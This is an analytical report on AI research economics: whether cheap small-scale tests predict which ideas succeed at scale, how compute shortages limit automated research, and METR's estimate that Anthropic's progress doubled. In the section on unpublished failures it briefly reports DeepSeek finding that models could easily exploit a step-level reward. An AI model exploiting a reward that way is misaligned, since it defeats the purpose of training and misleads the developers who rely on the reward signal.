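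An even longer run could reverse the result again on some tasks. On mathematical word problems, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens at a time did better than the ordinary model after 200 billion tokens of training, but worse after 500 billion.

DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewarded correct final answers, also failed on small models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. As their answers grew longer, they tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. A 32-billion-parameter model and two larger ones improved substantially. The version with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME.

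DeepSeek ran a promising pilot with about 30 billion parameters before it committed to the largest model. The largest run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which the company prices at $202,000, not counting the model it started from. Relative to the evidence it had, DeepSeek probably took a bigger risk earlier, when it decided to try larger models after two small ones had failed.

DeepSeek also applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. A small test could therefore have revealed the effect, but only with a suitable starting model. DeepSeek still advises researchers to use sufficiently large models when they test reinforcement learning from scratch, which is hard to do with only four GPUs.

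### Ideas that looked good and grew

Mixture-of-experts designs date from 1991, but for a long time nobody had shown a large benefit from activating only part of a very large network. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) attributes this to several practical problems, including that GPUs handle branching badly and that earlier experiments had used at most 600,000 images, probably too few to train a model with billions of parameters.

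"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" reports that its model with the smallest computing budget trained in 15 hours on 16 K40 GPUs, which Google paid for. With the same number of passes through the data, this model beat the best published result on a benchmark of about a billion words, using 6% of the computation. The idea was already attractive, and more data made it better. On the billion-word benchmark, adding experts brought diminishing returns once they held more than a billion parameters in total. With 100 billion words, adding experts kept helping up to 68 billion parameters. At that size, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 39% lower than for an ordinary model with the same computation.

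Researchers then disagreed about whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that it shrank, though the design would still help models with more than 900 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found that it grew. One likely reason is that the 2022 study used fixed datasets, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) notes, while the 2024 study varied the amount of training text as well as the size of the experts. So a laboratory could have measured the trend carefully and still got its direction wrong. Companies adopted the design anyway, and *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes it as mainstream in industry.

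Learning from examples in the prompt took a much larger and riskier training run. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and reportedly trained for a week on 32 TPUv3 chips, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). Its larger versions predicted text better than its smaller ones, and *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) says this motivated OpenAI to build the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

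Training a model that size on the same amount of text as GPT-2 would have taken more than 600,000 TPUv3 chip-hours, and OpenAI also increased the amount of text. OpenAI could predict part of what it would get for the money. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a scaling law in which a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the test error by about a fifth. But nobody could tell from that figure which tasks the model would be able to do.

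*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, compared models of different sizes on 42 benchmarks. Scores without examples in the prompt rose steadily with size, and scores with examples rose faster. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. Examples did not help on every task. *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

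*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) describes many of these abilities as ones that "emerge or amplify at scale". Small models show a trend if an ability amplifies, but they may show no sign of one that emerges. GPT-3's average scores look more like amplification, though an average over 42 benchmarks can hide tasks that small models failed.

### Ideas that small tests settled

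The original Transformer needed one machine with eight P100 GPUs. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the training time as 12 hours for the base version and 3.5 days for the big one. The big version beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points of BLEU, a standard score for translations. It also scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation. The mixture-of-experts model from a few months earlier had scored 40.56 after six days on 64 older GPUs.

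Google paid for the first runs, but outsiders could soon check the result. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) recommends the big version of the Transformer to anyone with a single 11-gigabyte GPU and at least a day for training. The experiments behind that advice took about four years of GPU time, roughly 50 times the GPU time of the original 3.5-day run, so working out how best to use an idea can take much more compute than showing that it works.

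Adam, a rule for updating a model's weights, was also easy to check. Kingma and Ba (2014), of the universities of Amsterdam and Toronto, reported experiments and gave a mathematical bound on how fast Adam converges. It used little memory and typically needed little tuning, so other researchers could try it in their own training with almost no extra resources. Six years later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to train all their models, including one with 632 million parameters. In their setting, it worked slightly better than the usual rule even for ResNets.

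Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts a trained model by adding small matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *LoRA* (2021), a Microsoft team found that this matched or beat adjusting every weight, both on small models such as GPT-2 and on GPT-3, so a test on GPT-2 was a good guide to quality on a model 100 times as large. The savings mattered most at the larger size, where LoRA cut the number of weights to train 10,000-fold and the memory needed threefold. Microsoft could also test the method on GPT-3 without repeating the model's original training.

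*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reduced the compute needed for a later stage of training by replacing reinforcement learning from human preferences with a simpler calculation. It did about as well as existing methods or better, with virtually no tuning.

### What the deciding runs cost

The table gives the approximate compute for one convincing run of each idea, where this is known or easy to estimate. The figures are only a rough guide because a chip from 2024 does far more work in an hour than one from 2017.

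| Idea | Small test | Convincing run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Good | Cheapest language model | 240 |
| Transformer | Good | Big translation model | 670 |
| Multi-token prediction | Bad | 13-billion-parameter model | 5,000 |
| Vision Transformer | Bad | Largest model | 30,000 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Bad | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000, plus the starting model |
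| Learning from examples in the prompt | Weak but improving | GPT-3 | over 600,000 |

Three of these six ideas looked bad in at least one reasonable small test, so small tests can lead researchers to reject good ideas. But none of the three needed the largest run of its day to prove itself. Multi-token prediction needed less compute than the "larger trial" in the report's first table, and the Vision Transformer needed less than the model it replaced. GPT-3 needed the most compute of the six, but results from smaller models had already suggested that its approach would work.

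A laboratory that spends all its experiment compute on $2 trials would lose ideas like these, but it could keep many of them by regularly spending $10,000 to $200,000 to retest an idea that had done badly. One near-frontier experiment costs as much as 70 to 1,400 such retests. The laboratory would also need large datasets and strong starting models, which leading companies already have but many universities lack.

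### The failures that nobody publishes

The list above is a biased sample because it includes only ideas that worked. Suppose laboratories persist with 20 ideas that failed small tests, and two of them succeed. If papers report only those two, persistence will look reliable, although it failed nine times out of ten. Now suppose laboratories drop another 1,000 ideas after small tests, ten of which would have worked at full size. No paper reports those ten, so small tests will look more reliable than they are.

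These two gaps in the record bias it in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. The table is especially unlikely to include ideas that look bad in every test short of a near-frontier run, if any exist, because few laboratories would have paid to find them.

Researchers do sometimes publish expensive failures, often as asides in papers about successes. Shazeer and colleagues found that their largest model, with 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than a model half its size. DeepSeek describes two approaches to reasoning that it gave up. One rewarded each step of a solution, but the company found that correct steps were hard to define and that models could easily exploit the reward. The other searched through possible answers as game-playing programs search through moves, but text allows far more continuations than chess. DeepSeek doesn't say what these attempts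 cost, and it warns that its failures don't prove that the approaches can't work.

GPT-3 involved the most expensive documented mistake in this set. According to the later Chinchilla analysis, it was trained on too little text for its size, so OpenAI could have got a better model for the same money. The Chinchilla researchers trained more than 400 models to find a better balance between model size and training text. OpenAI's run still counts as a success because the model impressed many people, and the waste became clear only two years later.

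Published rejections of small ideas are too rare, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) is a careful one. It tests whether training a language model on synthetic data first helps when ordinary text is plentiful. Synthetic data did not beat ordinary text at any of three compute budgets, the largest of which would cost about $12 a run at the prices assumed earlier. The paper also checked whether any variant was improving fast enough to catch up given more compute, and found no clear evidence of this. Every laboratory could run this check before dropping an idea. However, the largest budget was only nine times the smallest, so the check could easily miss a method that starts to help at a thousand times the compute.

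A laboratory could also estimate how many good ideas it is losing by retesting a random sample of the ideas it rejected. If 1% of its rejected ideas would do well in a $10,000 run, retesting 100 of them would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Finding none in 300 would be fairly strong evidence that the true share is below 1%. Those 300 retests would cost $3 million, about a fifth as much as one near-frontier experiment.

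### Cheaper tests that came later

Several of these ideas became much easier to test once researchers knew what to look for. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a smaller Vision Transformer on a public collection of 14 million images and reached 85.3% on ImageNet. Training it took about a tenth of the compute used for their largest model, and anyone who rented eight TPU cores could repeat it in around 30 days.

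Gloeckle and colleagues found toy problems on which multi-token prediction helps even tiny models. One requires the model to complete an invented name that appeared earlier in a story. Predicting two tokens at a time greatly helped models with up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage disappeared by 100 million. On an algebra problem, the method helped more than making the model three times larger. The name test also measures a simple form of learning from the prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 famous, so researchers can now study a little of that ability in models a thousandth of GPT-3's size.

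A test on these toy problems would have taken very little compute and favoured multi-token prediction, while the results from small programming models counted against it. But Gloeckle and colleagues used the toy problems to explain a benefit they had already seen in large models. Before seeing that benefit, a researcher would have had little reason to trust the results on invented names over those on programming problems.

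*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) derives a rule for adjusting the learning rate, the size of each training step, as a mixture-of-experts model grows in size and number of experts. With this rule, researchers need less trial and error at each new size.

Copying reasoning into a small model now takes little compute, though discovering it in the first place may still require a large run. DeepSeek trained small models on about 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. One with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5% on AIME, while a specialised model of the same size had reached 22.3% through reinforcement learning alone. A university can now study reasoning in such a model, but the model's training depends on answers that only the large model could supply.

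Researchers can also rescue an idea by finding out why it stops working in larger models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that starting a model's weights smaller than usual lowered the error by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. That trend would persuade most laboratories to give up. The researchers traced the decline to two other parts of the model that were suppressing the effect, and when they removed both obstacles, the gain came back.

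## Whether more thinking can replace experiments

If automated researchers can often work out why an idea fails at scale, as the small-initialisation researchers did, they will need fewer large experiments to find good ideas, and a chip shortage will affect their choices less. If they can't, adding more agents will mostly increase the wait for chips.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input to production can replace another. Here the inputs are cognitive labour and experiment compute. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. A laboratory can keep speeding up by adding labour alone if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is between zero and 1, the laboratory eventually needs more compute too.

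### A ceiling on speed

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes a product, K^α × L^(1 − α). When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add.

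Set today's compute, labour and pace all to 1, give the two inputs equal weight, and hold compute fixed. The pace is then

Y = [(1 + L^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ), times today's pace. However many agents the laboratory adds, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, at ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5, or about 6 times, at ρ = −0.4.

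| Labour | Pace at ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 900 times | 30 | 17 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

With ten times the labour, the four values of ρ give almost the same pace, so early results from automation are little help in estimating the ceiling.

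The formula also shows how much scarce compute limits a laboratory's progress. With a hundred times the labour and ρ = −0.4, another 1% of compute speeds up progress by 0.86%, while another 1% of labour speeds it up by only 0.14%. At ρ = 0, each adds 0.5%. The lower ρ is, the more a laboratory with abundant agents gains from saving compute.

### Davidson's case for a ρ near zero

Some researchers at Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4, which they derived from an estimate that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson, writing for Forethought, reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks the value for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

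Some of Davidson's arguments are reasons to distrust the borrowed estimates of ρ. Economists typically estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automation could change that ratio by a factor of thousands. They also count workers without allowing for workers who become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

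Substitution also gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its owners can find methods that suit a larger workforce, so estimates over longer periods tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking agents could reorganise research in days or weeks.

He gives more weight to the ceilings. A ρ below −0.3 would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could not make progress even ten times faster, which he finds implausible. He also doubts any ceiling below 30, because researchers with that much labour could optimise every part of the software, design far better experiments and stop the bad ones early, and factories have few comparable options. He ranks the strongest-link argument highest, which is that only one route to better AI has to avoid the compute shortage.

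The argument from ceilings is weaker than it looks because it infers ρ from an intuition about the maximum speed. Someone who finds a sixfold limit believable has no reason to change their estimate of ρ, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could take this position. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000 times. In the table, though, that choice already makes a threefold difference when labour has grown 900 times.

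### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on the elasticity, σ:

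ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu plotted one side against the other and found a slope of 2.58. So when compute became half as expensive relative to labour, companies used about six times as much of it per person. This suggests that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments that grow with the largest models. If so, a laboratory with six times the compute and training runs six times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. They therefore divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and used that as the input instead. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity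 of zero would mean that extra labour brings no extra progress without more near-frontier experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers, depending on whether we count raw compute or experiments. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies buy six times as much per employee, and the largest training runs also grow sixfold. If we count raw compute, companies buy much more when the price falls, which suggests that compute and thinking can replace each other. But a near-frontier experiment now costs three times as much relative to wages, and companies still buy as many per employee as before, which suggests that they can't easily replace experiments with more thinking.

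How much automation would speed up progress depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and 900 times the labour, progress would be about 300 times faster if the elasticity were 2.58, but no faster if it were zero.

The near-zero estimate has a serious flaw. Companies rarely disclose their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year, so the estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The higher estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the slope, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

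In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a laboratory can also get more out of its chips by extrapolating from small experiments. If it can judge an idea reliably at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant, which makes sense for a period when people did the research. If automated researchers became better at extrapolating, their thinking would increase the number of useful experiments, and a low elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments would matter much less.

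### What five researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies whether more thinking could replace experiments. The interviewees were to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times the cognitive labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

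The researchers thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very uncertain. In the production function with equal weights, those answers correspond to values of ρ from about −1 to −0.07, which include both the sceptics' range and Davidson's. The interviewers also asked how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if there were no bugs, if experiments were better designed, or if researchers ran them at smaller scale wherever possible.

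| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.05 times |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5–2 times | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–5 times | 2–4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in about 4 months | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "massively" faster |
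| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

Two of the five researchers expected almost nothing from smaller experiments and the other three expected a lot, even though all five knew the work at first hand. One researcher gave two examples of techniques that work only at scale: generative adversarial networks, in which two models train by competing, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. Choosing the smallest size that is still informative would only partly solve this problem.

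They were just as divided about how much choosing experiments better would help. One said that many people are already excellent at it and that noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so better selection could bring large gains. A third noted that agents could read the entire research literature. Estimates of the gain from setting priorities better across a whole project ranged from 5% to a hundredfold.

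Researcher 4 also expected ten years' worth of progress to take three or four years. The first three years' worth would take about four months, so the remaining seven would come only about two to two and a half times as fast as without the agents. The narrowing argument predicts this pattern of a fast start and a slower continuation. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the opposite, with larger gains over longer periods. Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are too few to show which pattern is right, and they were interviewed before coding agents had become part of the job.

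### Research taste

The interviewees disagreed partly about research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running before running them. Taste can be thought of, simply, as a multiplier on compute. If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from 5% of them, it gets five useful results. It could get ten either by doubling its chips or by choosing experiments well enough that 10% of them were useful.

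The share can't exceed 100%, so a laboratory that starts at 5% can gain at most twentyfold this way, unless it also finds more valuable results.

Much of a researcher's taste comes from watching experiments succeed and fail. It goes out of date, because what a researcher learned from last year's models may not hold for this year's. Suppose a team's taste grows with every experiment it sees and loses a tenth of its value each month. If the team loses half its chips, it runs 50 experiments a month instead of 100, and in time its taste falls by half too, so it gets 1.25 useful results a month instead of five. On this view, a shortage of compute eventually damages the skill that is supposed to make up for it. Agents could avoid this by learning more from each experiment, or by sharing records so that every copy learns from all of them.

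Researchers with limited compute might instead think longer about what to try, for example by coming up with many proposals and picking the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of proposals adds less than the one before. These figures assume that the laboratory can recognise the best proposal without testing it. If its predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the proposals' actual quality, choosing from 1,000 proposals gains about one standard deviation.

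The outlook for replacing experiments with thinking is better if the interviewee who suggested a power law was right. Suppose that ideas ten times as valuable are a hundred times as rare. The best of a hundred times as many proposals is then about ten times as valuable, so more thinking keeps producing better ideas, though someone still has to identify the best one.

Taste may also develop unevenly. If a laboratory runs thousands of small trials for every large experiment, its agents get far more chances to learn which small trials work than which large experiments do. Their judgement would then be best for small trials, where compute is least scarce, giving them another reason to stay with small tests.

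### A doubling at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was evidence from Anthropic, where agents already did much of the work. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

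The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

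METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in labour. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, estimates this increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, with ρ at 0, labour has to increase by the square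 of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because good ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The doubling falls in the part of the table where the results are much the same under every theory, so it doesn't prove that thinking can replace experiments. With twelve times the labour and no extra compute, methods would improve 3.5 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 2.6 times as fast at ρ = −0.4. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish between these rates. The same laboratory could therefore be on its way to a thousandfold acceleration, if ρ = 0, or more than a third of the way to its ceiling, if ρ = −0.4.

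In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They list experiment compute among the things that could weaken this feedback from better models to faster research, if it turns out to be a strong complement to AI capability.

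Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. The public therefore has very little evidence beyond METR's word that experiment compute is not yet holding Anthropic back.

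### How much of the credit belongs to chips

One possible reason is that Anthropic kept buying more compute for research. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule this out, and it is the basis of Tadepalli's reply to METR. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research). It is the production function with ρ = 0 and slightly more weight on labour.

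Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same chips, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But more productive researchers also make each chip more useful, so if the price per unit of compute stays the same however much the company uses, it should quadruple its research compute too. That multiplies the rate of progress by another 1.9, making it four times as fast overall.

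On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% gives AI 44% of the credit and compute 36%, with the other 20% unexplained.

As Tadepalli concedes, the assumption that compute has a constant price is the weak point. A company can get more research compute by renting chips or by taking them away from customers and training runs, and both are likely to get harder the more it does them. If extra compute gets expensive quickly, Anthropic would have added less of it and AI deserves more of the credit. But the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute to bring AI's share back up to 80%. Tadepalli also considers whether the company was just slow to move its chips, but finds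 this hard to believe because laboratories think about that decision every month.

Tadepalli is reasoning from incentives, but some of METR's interviews fit the account. According to Barlark, one researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said that code was no longer a bottleneck but ideas and compute still were.

In one sense the two sides may not disagree. If Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole acceleration, including the part due to the chips. But for the worry that research will narrow, it matters a great deal whether the acceleration came from more labour or more compute. A laboratory whose research compute grows in step with its labour has no unusual shortage, so we can learn little from it about how a laboratory would behave if its labour grew a hundredfold and its chips did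 not. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic in 2026 was still closer to the first case.

### Where the extra labour would go

Each of Davidson's routes to better AI has its own ρ, so a single elasticity for all of AI research hides the differences between them. Forethought's interviewees named some routes that depend little on chips. Improving prompts and scaffolding takes mostly labour. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job, takes so little compute that one researcher considered it limited by talent. Another would have most of the new workforce produce high-quality text to train the next model.

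Suppose a laboratory divides its research between scaffolding, where ρ is 0, and pretraining, where ρ is −0.4. At today's mix of labour and chips, pretraining produces twice as much progress as scaffolding for the same resources. If labour then grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, scaffolding goes 10 times as fast and pretraining 3.9 times as fast, according to the table. Taking scaffolding's original return as 1, the returns are now 10 for scaffolding and 7.8 for pretraining. The laboratory should switch to scaffolding, even though its pretraining ideas are no worse than before.

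Some of the labour might instead go into easing the shortage. One interviewee expected companies to have agents earn money for more chips. Another, who was thinking of robotics, said the best use of so much thinking would be to get feedback faster, because data from the physical world arrives slowly. These efforts would shift the laboratory's balance back toward pretraining.

Without them, moving to scaffolding is the right choice in this example for as long as good scaffolding ideas last. But if pretraining had started out three times as productive instead of twice, its return would be 11.7, compared with 10 for scaffolding, and a laboratory that still moved its agents to scaffolding would be showing streetlight bias.

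## Whether cheap ideas run out

Moving agents to the research that needs the least compute helps only while good ideas remain there. Researchers in any field tend to use up the easier ideas first. Progress can still speed up if the number of researchers grows faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. The returns parameter, r, measures how these two rates compare.

### From one doubling to the next

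Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the economy as a whole. In a simple version for AI, software efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R × A^(1 − β)

R is research effort per year, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Moving the A terms to one side gives A^(β − 1) dA = δR dt. Integrating both sides over time shows that A^β is proportional to cumulative research effort (ignoring a small starting value). Efficiency, A, is therefore proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so each time cumulative effort doubles, efficiency doubles r = 1/β times.

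Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(1 − β), which rises with A if β is below 1, or equivalently if r is above 1.

Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many agents share the work. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Forethought gives examples in which the first doubling takes a month:

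| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 |

Progress can start very fast even when r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months before progress becomes very slow. An r above 1 can't last forever, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips.

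### Estimates close to 1

If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled every year, so r is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, for an r of 1.07.

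Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including two from a 2025 essay by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so they can't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

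The growth rate of efficiency is uncertain. For the whole process of building a model, Cunningham and colleagues list one published estimate of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold. If effort triples every year, the first implies an r of 1.1 and the second an r of 2.1. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress could keep accelerating by itself, while learning everything else in the model would remove 24%.

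Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers, which misses ideas that come from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are standard in language models but draw heavily on work in computer vision. Agents have also begun to add effort that older data don't cover. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows sixfold a year and efficiency still triples, r is only about 0.6.

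The most important problem for a laboratory with scarce compute is that research depends on compute as well as agents. Ho and Whitfill consider a formula in which research effort is a weighted product of labour and compute, with about two-thirds of the weight on compute, roughly its share of research spending. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the number of agents then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This cuts the effective r to a third, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Under this formula, progress would accelerate only if the original r were above 3.

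Ho and Whitfill think the data and the models are both too weak to treat 0.63 as a forecast. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers compute budgets of random sizes and seeing how much they discover. This experiment could also show whether researchers with small budgets choose different ideas.

Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 doesn't include this correction. The compute in the model runs the agents, and Tadepalli says the model can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would stop an acceleration. Software progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, but that percentage doesn't account for a shortage of experiment compute, which is the shortage that matters most here.

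### Two pools of ideas

Jones's equation describes the state of a field with one number, its efficiency so far. Cunningham and Shetty point out that two equally advanced fields can have very different ideas left to test. One laboratory may have tested every idea that a small experiment can settle, while another has reached the same efficiency with half of those ideas still untested.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. A laboratory has a budget of 50 units a year and 100 cheap ideas, each of which costs 1 unit and brings a gain of 1. It could also spend 50 units on a large project that brings no gain itself but opens up another 100 cheap ideas. It can spend at most 25 units a year on the project, because the second half depends on the results of the first. The table shows the total gain by the end of each year.

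| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap ideas first | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Start the project at once | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Start the project in year 2 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Never start the project | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The laboratory that tests all its cheap ideas first is ahead for two years and then makes no progress for the next two. During that second period it can spend only half its budget, because it has no cheap ideas left and the project can't use more money. It reaches 200 a year later than the laboratory that started the project immediately.

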